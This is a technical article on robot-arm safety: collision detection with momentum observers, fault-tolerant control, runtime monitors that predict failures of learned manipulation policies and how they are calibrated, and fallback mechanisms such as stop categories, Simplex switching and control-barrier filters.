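Haddadin and colleagues drove a lightweight arm into the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 metres a second. The contact lasted about 10 milliseconds, and the collision alarm came about 5 milliseconds after the impact began. The arm's flexible joints caused much of this delay, because they had to bend before the torque sensors could register the impact. A learned arm policy with an inference delay of 100 milliseconds would still have been computing its next actions when the contact ended.

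In another experiment, a person blocked the fourth link with a hand while the arm's joints turned at top speeds of 50 to 80 degrees a second. The residuals at joints 2 and 4 crossed their thresholds, but those at joints 1 and 3 did not, because the force happened to produce no torque about them. The method correctly identified the fourth link. Each threshold was 5 per cent of the joint's maximum torque, or between 1.75 and 9 newton-metres, and Haddadin and colleagues report no false alarms with these thresholds anywhere in the workspace. After the alarm, the arm took about 200 milliseconds to stop, far longer than detection took in the crash test.

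A higher *K* would make the residual react sooner. In simulated head impacts, the residual rose almost immediately when *K* was 500 per second or more, but on the real arm, noise, model errors and communication delays limited *K* to between 25 and 75. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) describes the same trade-off between fast detection and false alarms, and adds inertial sensors to ease it on parallel robots, in which several legs support a platform.

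A high-pass filter can also help by removing the slowly changing part of the residual. Errors in the arm's model mostly change slowly, while a hard impact is sudden, so the filtered signal allows a lower collision threshold. But the filter would also remove the steady residuals of the weak motor and the biased encoder in the earlier example. Haddadin and colleagues suggest running several filters in parallel, which would allow one version of the residual to detect impacts and another lasting faults.

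### The error that friction leaves

The observer cannot distinguish contact with a hand from unmodeled friction. Without contact, its residual follows the sum of the model's errors, including errors in the friction estimate and the mass at the gripper, plus sensor noise. Haddadin and colleagues set the threshold by recording the largest residual over a long set of contact-free motions and adding a small margin. This limits false alarms, but contact that produces less torque than the worst friction error goes undetected.

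Where the arm measures torque makes a large difference, because most of the friction is in the motor and gearbox. A torque sensor mounted after the gears measures the torque that reaches the link, so this friction does not distort the measurement. With such sensors, the momentum observer in Haddadin and colleagues' tests correctly measured the weight of an unknown 2.4-kilogram load during motion. It also located a one-kilogram weight on a resting arm to within about 1.2 centimetres.

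Chen, Pan and Toker (2026), in *Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control*, ran a momentum observer on a Franka arm using commanded rather than measured torque. The arm wiped the inside of a bowl while a person pushed on its body, and a force sensor at the tip provided the true values. The observer's root-mean-square error was 7.51 newtons, which exceeded even the largest force they used to collect training data, 4 newtons. The observer had worked well in simulation, but on the real arm its output changed with the pose even when nothing touched the arm.

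### Learning the part that physics misses

Chen and colleagues kept the physical observer and trained a small neural network to predict the observer's error. The network receives the joint angles and speeds and outputs a correction to the estimated force. It learned from 355,000 samples, with force sensor readings as the correct values, and does not need the sensor after training. The correction reduced the typical error from 7.51 to 0.96 newtons.

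Pushing on the arm's elbow changed the joint speeds, which made the network's force estimates less accurate. A seven-joint arm can swing its elbow while its gripper stays still, so Chen and colleagues removed this part of the motion from the network's input. The overall error fell to 0.73 newtons. During the two periods when somebody pushed the arm, the error fell from 2.02 to 0.80 newtons in one and from 0.88 to 0.41 newtons in the other.

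These are large improvements, but Chen and colleagues tested only a few trajectories and kinds of disturbance. They measured the accuracy of the force estimate, not the rate of false or missed alarms. A network that learns to remove errors can also hide faults. If a motor is already weak when engineers collect the training data, the network will learn to treat its missing torque as normal.

Learned estimates are more useful on low-cost arms, because their motor current is a poor guide to torque. *NeuralActuator* (Dou, Onyemelukwe et al., 2026) describes a network that estimates the motor torque, the force on the gripper and the probability of contact. Its inputs are the commands, joint angles, speeds, currents, voltages and temperatures from the current time step and the previous eight. Policies that had learned from demonstrations succeeded more often when they were given the force estimates.

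The network also outputs a score for each motor's condition. To train it, Dou and colleagues restricted the arm's third joint with rubber bands and recorded pick-and-place movements with and without a 200-gram load. Including both was sensible because the network has to distinguish a restricted joint from a heavier load, the same ambiguity as between the weak motor and the cup. They report accurate classification. But all the faulty examples involved the same joint and the same kind of restriction, so the result is little evidence that the network would recognise a worn gear or an overheating motor.

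Other learned detectors output an alarm directly. According to *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots* (2025), CollisionNet uses a convolutional network to predict collisions from joint-sensor data, while Park and colleagues feed the output of a momentum observer into a learned classifier to avoid setting thresholds by hand. The second approach keeps the physical model, so an engineer can inspect the residual when the classifier's output is unexpected. Both approaches still require someone to choose how many false alarms to accept.

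### Working with a fault

Fault-tolerant control keeps a machine working after a part breaks. In the passive version, engineers design one fixed controller that works acceptably both on the healthy machine and under a chosen set of faults. In the active version, the system detects and identifies the fault, then changes the controller to suit it.

Ordinary feedback provides some passive fault tolerance. If the shoulder joint has a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian and a feedforward torque that cancels gravity, a motor that delivers 10 per cent less torque than commanded lets the horizontal arm sag by only 1.3 degrees before the spring term makes up the difference. This response needs no diagnosis, so a late or wrong diagnosis can't affect it, but it doesn't correct the error from the biased encoder.

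An active system could divide every command by 0.9 and remove the sag, provided the motor has torque to spare. It could also subtract the two-degree bias from the encoder reading, which extra stiffness could not correct. Both corrections depend on the right diagnosis. If the residual came from the 320-gram cup and the motor was healthy, dividing by 0.9 would still hold the arm level until the gripper released the cup, but the joint would then push upwards with 2.2 newton-metres too much. Active control is therefore safest for faults with a distinctive pattern, and slowing down or stopping may be wiser when the fault is ambiguous.

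### When a learned policy gives the commands

The momentum observer works the same way under a learned policy as under a hand-written program, because it uses the torque and the measured motion and doesn't depend on how the controller chose that torque. Haddadin and colleagues list this independence as one of its main advantages. Some simpler methods can fail under a learned policy. One industrial scheme records the motor torques along a path and raises an alarm if they differ on the next run, which doesn't work for a policy that produces a new path every time. Another compares the motor torque with the torque the planned trajectory should require, and becomes unreliable when the plan is jerky or the arm doesn't follow it closely. A policy that switches between mismatched action chunks can cause both problems.

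The thresholds still depend on the motion. If engineers set them from slow, smooth test movements and the policy then moves abruptly, the model's errors may exceed any recorded in those tests. Engineers should therefore record contact-free motions produced by the policy, and repeat this after retraining.

*Robot Collisions* treats any external torque as a possible collision, but some tasks require contact, such as pushing a plug into a socket. *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (2022) handles this by measuring the force at the gripper, calculating the joint torques it should cause and subtracting them from the residual. The remainder comes from contact elsewhere on the arm. A policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses the motion from images and the gripper's pose, and a lower-level controller changes its behaviour when the observer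 detects such contact.

A learned policy may also compensate for a fault well enough to hide it. Suppose the shoulder encoder slowly develops the two-degree bias, so the gripper ends up too low. A policy with a wrist camera may correct for the visible offset between the gripper and the cup by outputting slightly higher targets until the grasp succeeds. The joint controller reports no error and the success rate stays the same, so neither gives a reason to inspect the arm. This is an argument from how feedback works, and nobody seems to have measured how often it happens. The policy would have to be good at corrections, which many policies trained by imitation are not.

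The fault would still appear in the physical residual, because the policy can't change how gravity acts on the arm. In the single-joint example it is at most 0.7 newton-metres, far below the 9 newton-metres that Haddadin and colleagues used as the collision threshold for a shoulder joint, so a collision detector would miss it for months. Problems might start only when something blocks the camera's view or a second fault uses up the remaining margin.

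A slower test could find the fault earlier. The arm could hold a few fixed poses at the start of each day, with the policy switched off and the gripper empty, while a cumulative-sum test compares the residuals with those from previous days. The fixed poses remove most of the variation in load and motion, and the empty gripper rules out the cup as a cause. This test would also find a weak motor, but detecting a bad decision requires monitoring the policy itself.

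## Detecting that a learned policy is failing

When a policy opens the gripper ten centimetres above the saucer, the residuals from the previous section stay small because nothing in the arm is broken. The cup lands about 0.14 seconds later, too soon for the robot to react to an image of it falling. To catch such a failure, engineers add a runtime monitor, a program that checks the policy while it acts.

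A monitor can use the camera images, the joint readings and the policy's planned actions, as well as the network's internal values if engineers have access to them. It cannot measure an outcome that hasn't happened yet, or anything the sensors miss, such as how firmly the fingers hold a cup. It therefore turns the available signals into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

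Researchers test monitors on recorded runs that ended in success or failure. The detection rate is the share of failed runs with an alarm at any point, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs with one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm. ROC-AUC, which needs no alarm threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. For both balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC, 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

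### Successive plans that disagree

When a policy predicts 50 actions but executes only 25 before predicting again, the unused half of the old action chunk covers the same moments as the first half of the new one. If the two halves differ greatly, the policy may be wavering.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor built partly on this overlap. One component, STAC, samples many chunks at each query and compares the distributions of their overlapping parts. An arm can also move steadily without making progress, so a second component asks a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) whether the task is progressing. Neither component needs recordings of failures. Agia tested Sentinel on simulated tasks such as closing a box and on a real robot that tucks in a chair.

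Sampling many chunks is slow. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, measured 67 milliseconds for one query of the VLA π0.5 and 224 milliseconds with STAC, using 32 samples. The monitor described by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, avoids this by using only the chunk that the policy outputs anyway. It measures disagreement as

$$\text{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(H-s)\,D}\sum_{i=0}^{H-s-1}\big\|a_{t+i\,|\,t-s}-a_{t+i\,|\,t}\big\|^2$$

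where *H* is the chunk length, *s* is the number of actions executed before the next query and *D* is the number of values in each action. The first term inside the bars is the action that the old chunk planned for a given moment, and the second is the new chunk's action for the same moment.

Suppose the old chunk would have moved the gripper to 12, 14 and 16 centimetres along the table. If the new chunk moves it to 12, 13 and 14, the mean squared difference is 1.7 square centimetres. If the new chunk turns back to 8, 6 and 4, the difference is 74.7 square centimetres.

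ActProbe's other signal is the size of the chunk, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared values. When actions are relative motions, a large size means large movements. Huang and colleagues associate these with the oversized corrections that often precede a failure. If actions were absolute positions, the size would mostly reflect where the arm is. A recurrent network with about 24,000 parameters combines both signals with the elapsed time and the task description, and outputs a probability of failure. One calculation takes about 3 milliseconds.

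A policy may change its plan for a good reason, so *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) treats only persistent disagreement between plans as a warning. It divides the difference between plans by the speed of the planned motion, because a one-centimetre mismatch matters more during a slow insertion than during a fast reach. It then smooths the resulting score, giving the newest value a weight of 0.1 and the previous smoothed score a weight of 0.9. After a lasting change, the smoothed score takes seven queries to move halfway to its new level, or about three and a half seconds if the policy replans every half second.

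A policy that confidently reaches for the wrong place produces no disagreement between chunks. Real-time chunking would probably also weaken the signal, because it pushes each new chunk towards the previous one and so removes some of the disagreement that the monitor measures.

### Observations unlike the training data

Another approach assumes that policies fail when they encounter something unfamiliar. FAIL-Detect, published by Xu and colleagues in 2025, compared several monitors that learn without failed runs. According to *SAFE* (2025), a paper on monitoring VLAs, the two best methods in that comparison both used a network to model familiar data. One of them, random network distillation, works like this:

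1. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation from successful runs into a list of numbers.
2. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers from the same observations.
3. During a new run, both networks process the current observation, and the difference between their outputs is the score.

The second network was trained only on familiar observations, so its error tends to be larger on unfamiliar ones. The other method, LogpZO, estimates how probable an observation is under the training data. FIPER, by Römer and colleagues, combines random network distillation with a measure of how widely the policy's sampled actions spread.

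Seligmann and colleagues use a formula that is easier to follow by hand. They take the values *f* from the last layer of the policy's network and compute their squared Mahalanobis distance from the training data:

$$s = (f-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)$$

Here μ is the mean of the training values and Σ is their covariance, which measures how widely they spread and how they vary together. As a simple analogy, suppose *f* were the cup's position. If the training positions had a standard deviation of 5 centimetres from left to right and 1 centimetre from front to back, a cup 5 centimetres to the left of the mean would score 1 and a cup 5 centimetres in front of it would score 25. The real method uses many more values, computes one distance for each action in the chunk and keeps the largest.

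Seligmann and colleagues point out that a policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene, such as one with a new tablecloth, and can fumble a cup in a scene that looks ordinary. They therefore raise an alarm if either the distance or the smoothed disagreement passes its threshold. They tested this combination on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per policy on each. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for some of these tests. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the detection rate, and an area of 1 is perfect.

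| Task and policy | Chunk disagreement | Feature distance | Either one | STAC | FIPER's action spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.31 |

Chunk disagreement did better than feature distance with the blocks and cups, but worse with the drawer. The combination was seldom the best, but it never did very badly. STAC was the best method on two of these four tests and nearly useless on another, so a good result on one task is weak evidence that a method will work on the next. Seligmann and colleagues had to use recordings to test the two methods on the right, because the repeated sampling was too slow for live control.

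### The policy's internal activations

If recordings of failures are available, a monitor can learn to recognize failure from the policy's internal values. *SAFE* builds on the observation that a VLA's internal values fall in the same region during failing runs, even when the tasks differ. In one example, the values entered that region only once the robot dropped a pot.

The simpler of the two SAFE monitors passes the last layer's values *e* at each step through a small network *g*. A function σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, and the monitor adds up the results so far:

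$$s_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t}\sigma\big(g(e_k)\big)$$

Suppose each normal step adds 0.1 to the score and each step after the robot drops the pot adds 0.6. The score is 2 after 20 normal steps and 8 after 10 more steps with the pot on the floor. Unlike the cumulative-sum test, this sum subtracts nothing, so it also rises during successful runs. SAFE therefore uses a threshold that changes with time.

This monitor's ROC-AUC, averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, was 81.4 per cent on tasks from its training and 78.0 per cent on new ones. LogpZO fell from 79.7 to 71.0 per cent on the same data. The monitor's smaller drop supports the idea that different tasks share some signs of failure.

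Huang and colleagues tested SAFE and ActProbe on the same runs, using only the first quarter of each run. These are the ROC-AUC values for tasks absent from training. RoboCasa is a simulator of household tasks. The version of STAC here uses one sampled chunk.

| Policy and simulator | ActProbe | STAC, one sample | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 71.4% | 65.2% | 58.9% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 73.8% | – | 67.9% |
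| GR00T, RoboCasa | 76.3% | 73.8% | 61.5% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 73.8% | 66.0% | 71.0% |

On familiar tasks the ranking was less clear, and a version of SAFE beat ActProbe in two of five settings. Internal values also encode what the scene looks like, so a small network trained on them may learn the appearance of the training tasks along with the signs of failure. Planned actions contain less information about appearance.

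Another weakness of SAFE is that its training data labels only whole runs. A run that goes well for 20 seconds and then fails teaches the monitor to treat those 20 seconds as signs of failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the training objective to avoid this. One term requires the highest score in each failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful run, without specifying when that peak should occur. A second term finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and pushes the scores after it above the scores before it.

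On LIBERO-10 with OpenVLA, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 83.4 per cent on new tasks, compared with 77.5 per cent for SAFE. On a real xArm 6 arm, its balanced accuracy was between 91 and 97 per cent over two groups of tasks, such as stacking cubes and placing a toy carrot in a bowl. Each of the four real test sets contained only 36 or 40 runs, and SAFE's accuracy on them ranged from 78 to 99 per cent.

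### Predicted outcomes and task progress

All the signals so far describe the present state or the plan. ReAP, the monitor by Liu and colleagues, also estimates where the plan will lead. Its two parts train one after the other on successful and failed runs.

The detector turns the current camera images into a compact description, then computes a risk score from it. The training target for this score is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one. The predictor uses the current description and the next ten planned actions to estimate what the description will be after those actions. The detector's final layer turns that estimate into a second risk score. An alarm goes off if either score passes its threshold.

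The predictor can respond to a failure before it is visible in the current image. For example, if the arm is holding the cup above the table and the next actions open the gripper, the current image looks normal but the predicted image does not. To check that the predictor used the actions, Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task, and balanced accuracy fell from 76.4 to 66.5 per cent.

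The predictor and the detector caught partly different failures. In one test with OpenVLA, both raised an alarm in 41 of 75 failed runs, the predictor alone in 17 and the detector alone in 4. Results were mixed on two small real arms, where balanced accuracy over 40 test runs per task was 71 per cent for folding cloth, 80 per cent for picking up cubes and 90 per cent for stacking plates. On simulated tasks it had not been trained on, ReAP reached only 68 per cent, barely ahead of the other monitors.

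A progress monitor instead estimates how much of the task is complete. Liu and colleagues adapted RoboMeter, a vision-language model trained on robot recordings, to do this from eight past images. The monitor raises an alarm when estimated progress falls below that of successful runs at the same elapsed time. Its balanced accuracy nearly matched that of ReAP's detector (73.9 against 74.4 per cent with OpenVLA), but each estimate took 109 milliseconds instead of 10. It also gave high progress scores to some failed runs, apparently because it missed small visual differences.

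General vision-language models are slower still. Park and colleagues asked one with 8 billion parameters to judge each moment of a run from the images so far. Each judgement took 2.3 seconds, and balanced accuracy was 71.2 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for their own monitor. They applied a strict rule to the model, in which a single "failure" verdict marked the whole run as a failure. If such a model were wrong only once in 100 independent verdicts, it would still raise a false alarm in 63 per cent of runs with 100 verdicts. Requiring several failure verdicts in a row might have narrowed the gap in accuracy.

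### A threshold from successful runs

Conformal calibration sets an alarm threshold from recordings of successful runs, without assuming how the scores are distributed. Suppose an engineer has 30 such recordings, none used in training, and accepts false alarms in at most 10 per cent of successful runs. The engineer notes the highest score in each run and sorts the 30 peaks from smallest to largest.

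If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the combined order. With the threshold at the *k*th smallest of the 30 peaks, the new peak exceeds it in 31 − *k* of those 31 cases. For *k* = 27 the chance of a false alarm is 4/31, or 12.9 per cent. For *k* = 28 it is 3/31, or 9.7 per cent, so the 28th smallest peak is the lowest threshold that meets the limit. In general,

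$$k = \big\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\big\rceil$$

where *n* is the number of recordings, α is the limit and the brackets mean rounding up. Huang and colleagues calibrate ActProbe's single threshold by this method. The number of recordings restricts the choice of limit. With 30 runs, the strictest possible limit is 1/31, or 3.2 per cent, and a limit of 1 per cent needs at least 99 runs.

The 10 per cent is an average over all the sets of 30 runs that the engineer might have recorded. Any one set may be unusually calm and give a threshold that is too low. With 30 runs, there is a 41 per cent chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10 per cent and a 4 per cent chance that it is above 20 per cent.

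The calculation uses no failed runs, so it does not limit how many failures a monitor can miss. A monitor that scored each run at random would still meet the limit on false alarms, raising them in about 10 per cent of successful runs, but it would detect only about 10 per cent of failures.

The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that the new run could have appeared anywhere among the recorded ones without looking out of place. New lighting, a new task or a retrained policy can break this condition. Park and colleagues tested a distance-based monitor for π0 with limits between 15 and 25 per cent. Their accuracy figures imply false alarms in roughly 14 per cent of successful runs on familiar tasks and in at least half of those on new tasks.

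Many monitors need a threshold that varies over time, because scores naturally rise at delicate moments such as a grasp. If the threshold at each moment is set separately to allow false alarms in 10 per cent of successful runs, 88 per cent of successful runs would trigger at least one false alarm over 20 independent moments. Park and colleagues avoid this by calibrating on whole runs. They use part of the recordings to find the usual score and spread at each moment. They then express each remaining run's scores as multiples of that spread above the usual score, and calibrate on the largest multiple in each run. When Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches for ReAP's detector with OpenVLA, balanced accuracy was 74.4 per cent with whole-run calibration and 61.8 per cent with separate limits, though the separate limits gave much earlier alarms.

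When two monitors are used together, their false-alarm limits add up. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the detector and predictor each had a limit of 15 per cent, so the limit for a false alarm from either was 30 per cent. False alarms occurred in 28 per cent of successful runs with OpenVLA (21 of 75) and about 3 per cent with π0 (3 of 90).

### When failures are rare

A monitor with a good detection rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a policy fails in 2 per cent of runs, and its monitor detects 90 per cent of failures but also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, 20 fail and the monitor detects 18 of them. It also raises an alarm in 49 of the 980 successful runs. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27 per cent, are real.

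If the same policy failed in half its runs, the detector would raise 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 95 per cent of alarms would be real. Failure rates in research tests are much closer to this second case. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, between 20 and 52 per cent of runs failed. With OpenVLA, the test above gave 62 correct alarms and 21 false ones. If only 2 per cent of runs failed and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 1,000 runs would produce about 17 correct alarms and 274 false ones.

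In the first example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1.8 per cent for at least half of the alarms to be real. Conformal calibration needs at least 54 successful recordings to set a limit that low. A stricter threshold also lowers the detection rate, so the improvement would be smaller than calculated here. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how disruptive each one is. Pausing for half a second 49 times in 1,000 runs may be tolerable, but calling a person to the robot each time probably isn't.

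### How early the alarms come

An alarm prevents harm only if it leaves enough time to act. Liu and colleagues ran the ten long tabletop tasks of LIBERO-10 and compared the time of the first alarm in each failed run with the time the failure began, as judged afterwards by a vision-language model from the recording. The false-alarm rates below follow from their detection counts and balanced accuracies, averaged over limits from 5 to 25 per cent. Lead is given as a percentage of the run's length and is positive when the alarm came before the failure began.

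| Monitor | OpenVLA: detected | False alarms | Lead | π0: detected | False alarms | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | – | – | – | 94% | 78% | +7.6% |
| Random network distillation | 67% | 24% | −13.8% | 84% | 9% | −4.4% |
| LogpZO | 30% | 24% | −7.4% | 84% | 12% | −9.7% |
| FIPER | 68% | 7% | −48.7% | 85% | 12% | −17.7% |
| SAFE | 49% | 12% | −5.0% | 84% | 11% | −1.9% |
| ReAP | 81% | 27% | +8.1% | 78% | 5% | +4.5% |

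Most of these alarms came after the failure had begun, so they mainly predicted that the task would fail. FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy with OpenVLA, but its average alarm came almost half a run too late. A failed run in this test lasted 535 frames, which suggests that the robot continued until a time limit. If so, a timer that went off once nearly all successful runs had finished would detect every failure with few false alarms, but too late to prevent any of them.

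STAC's early alarms are not impressive either, because a monitor that raises an alarm in most runs, whether or not they fail, will often be early by chance. ReAP's lead is more meaningful, particularly with π0, where false alarms were rare. With OpenVLA, the lead was 8.1 per cent of 535 frames, which is 43 steps, or about two seconds if the robot acts 20 times a second. But the lead is an average over detected failures only, so individual alarms may have come too late.

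Liu and colleagues implemented the competing monitors themselves, and their choice of settings affected the results. They trained SAFE with ReAP's gradually rising target, which gave it a balanced accuracy of 68.7 per cent with OpenVLA and an average detection time of 64 per cent of the run. With SAFE's original labels, its balanced accuracy was 79.7 per cent, but its average detection time was 93 per cent of the run. These averages count each missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. Park and colleagues also found that SAFE tended to be late, by 27 per cent of the run on new tasks with OpenVLA, while their own monitor was early by 2 to 8 per cent on average. To check the start times that their vision-language model had assigned to 76 failures, they showed them to four researchers, who agreed with 91 per cent.

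A monitor can do better than chance in the first quarter of a run by recognising a hard task, so Huang and colleagues' scores from that stage don't show that monitors can warn of errors even earlier. ActProbe receives the task description, and in Liu and colleagues' tests with π0.5 the success rate ranged from 20 per cent for putting bread in a skillet to 72.5 per cent for pressing an alarm clock. A warning based on task difficulty could help someone decide whether to start the task, but it doesn't indicate when the arm will do something wrong.

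To prevent harm, an alarm must also leave the robot enough time to respond. A monitor based on chunks updates only when the policy runs, perhaps every half second, and the arm in Haddadin and colleagues' blocking experiment needed about 0.2 seconds to stop. ReAP's predictor has an advantage because it can check a chunk before the arm carries it out. On the real arms, however, Liu and colleagues only recorded the alarms and let the robots continue, so the experiment can't show whether intervening would have helped.

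The closest evidence comes from simulation, where Park and colleagues sampled several action chunks from π0 at each decision and executed the one with the lowest failure score. The success rate rose from 83.4 to 87.4 per cent, which suggests that the score contains some usable information before the robot acts.

Task failure and harm also don't always occur together. An arm that freezes beside the saucer fails without hurting anyone, and an arm can knock over a glass but still deliver the cup. In *RoboPRO*, some arms collided with something and still finished the task. A monitor trained on task outcomes learns to treat such runs as normal. Detecting harmful contact requires either training labels for it or a separate safeguard such as the momentum observer.

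### When something changes during the task

The monitor is most likely to raise a false alarm when the policy is recovering well. Suppose somebody moves the cup during the reach and the policy correctly turns towards its new position. The new chunk differs sharply from the old one, so the disagreement score jumps. If training never included a cup that moved, the images may also look unfamiliar.

Smoothing helps with a single change of plan, but it delays the response to a real failure. ReAP's predictor might distinguish the two cases better, because it should predict a lower risk for a chunk that leads back to the cup than for one that continues to the empty spot. Its training data would need to include similar recoveries.

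The tests above provide little evidence on this point. Park and colleagues left their real robot undisturbed so that every failure arose from the policy's own behaviour. Seligmann and colleagues used LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that changes the scene before the run begins. A monitor tested in this way may recognise a policy's habitual mistakes but be unable to tell a successful recovery from a failed one.

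The paired trials in *LIBERO-MAX* would suit a direct test of a failure monitor, because they include many recoveries and many failures after a change. A useful monitor would raise more alarms in the disturbed trials that failed than in those that recovered, and would raise them before the policy's mistake became irreversible. A monitor that only detected the moved cup would raise alarms in both groups, so counting alarms after the change would not be enough.

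Calibration also needs to include disturbed runs. A threshold from 30 undisturbed runs gives no limit on false alarms when people move things. If the engineer records 30 runs in which somebody moved the cup and the policy still succeeded, setting the threshold at the 28th smallest peak gives the same 10 per cent limit for disturbances of that kind. That threshold would probably be higher, so the monitor would miss more real failures.

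## What the robot does after an alarm

An alarm from a fault detector or runtime monitor prevents harm only if the robot still has time to do something safer. Car engineers call the available time the fault-tolerant time interval, which ISO 26262 defines as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event (*Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, 2024). Detection, decision and physical response must all fit within this interval.

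Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second, takes 0.5 seconds to detect a problem and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 43 \text{ metres}$$

If the obstacle is 40 metres away, the car hits it at 6.3 metres a second. Each extra half second of detection adds 10 metres to the stopping distance. A robot arm's gripper moving at 0.5 metres a second can travel 30 centimetres after something goes wrong if the monitor updates every half second and the joints take 0.2 seconds to stop. Safety standards for arms use similar arithmetic to set a protective separation distance from people.

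The end of the interval is often hard to determine. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but usually judge subjectively when the hazard begins. With a learned policy, the start can be unclear too, because the policy can take a bad action without any fault. The cup the policy dropped in the previous section landed before the arm could have stopped, so only checking the action before it ran could have helped.

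### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The table combines Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* with ManualsLib's *Glossaries*, part of a robot manual.

| Category | Power to the motors | Motion of the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its path |
| 1 | On until the arm has stopped, then cut | Slows down along its path |
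| 2 | Stays on | Slows down along its path, then holds still under power |

Category 0 is useful when the controller may be faulty, because it does not rely on the controller to slow the arm. Category 2 allows the quickest restart, but a control fault could move the arm again. wenglor's *Stop Category* rules out Category 2 for stopping a machine when there is danger.

Each kind of stop can cause harm. If a gripper needs power to hold an object, cutting the power drops the load. If the arm has clamped someone's hand against the table, locking the brakes keeps the hand trapped, so the arm may need to back away first. A balancing robot needs its motors to stay upright. If its mass were one metre above the floor and it was leaning 2 degrees when the motors switched off, it would be leaning 30 degrees about 1.1 seconds later. A car that stops in a live lane can cause a rear-end collision, which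 is one reason to design automated vehicles to pull over.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture replaces an untrusted controller with a simpler one before the situation becomes unsafe. Engineers originally developed it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while they were running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines an unverified high-performance controller, such as a learned policy, with a verified fallback controller and a rule for switching between them.

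The robot has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback, starting from that state, can keep the system within the recoverable states indefinitely. A state can therefore be currently safe but already unrecoverable.

Suppose the fallback brakes the car at 6 metres per second squared and the switching rule runs ten times a second. At 20 metres a second, the car needs 33.3 metres to stop, so it is still recoverable 34 metres from a stationary lorry. If the learned planner now accelerates at 3 metres per second squared until the next check, the car will be 32 metres from the lorry and travelling at 20.3 metres a second. It then needs 34.3 metres to stop. Even if the fallback brakes fully, the car hits the lorry at 5.3 metres a second.

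The rule must therefore allow for the worst action the planner could take before the next check. In this example, it should switch whenever the lorry is less than 36.4 metres away. A brake delay of 0.2 seconds would add about 4 metres to that distance. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common version of this calculation, which shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on the fastest possible change of state and the length of a time step.

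Other versions compute the reachable set, every state the vehicle could reach within a given time. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the car switches to its fallback if this set overlaps an obstacle or the reachable set of another vehicle. An aircraft example in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. This manoeuvre can work only while the aircraft has enough height.

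If engineers underestimate the recoverable region, the fallback takes over too often and the robot gets little done. If they overestimate it, the fallback takes over too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) identifies this estimate as the main constraint on a safe switching rule and notes that some designs use several fallbacks to avoid being too cautious.

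In the traditional design, the fallback controller keeps control permanently after a switch. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a way to return control to the neural network and to retrain it after it acts unsafely. They applied this method, described in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, to a ground rover among obstacles and an artificial pancreas. The condition for switching back should be stricter than the condition for switching away, or the two controllers may alternate rapidly near the boundary.

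### Changing a command as little as possible

A control-barrier filter adjusts the policy's commands instead of replacing them. Engineers choose a function *h* of the state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. In a simple example, *h* is the distance between the gripper and a safety margin around somebody's hand. The filter requires

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive number. The closer the gripper is to the margin, the more slowly it may approach. At each control step, the filter solves

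$$\min_u \|u-u_{nom}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

where *u*<sub>nom</sub> is the policy's command and *u* is the command that goes to the robot. If the policy's command already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged.

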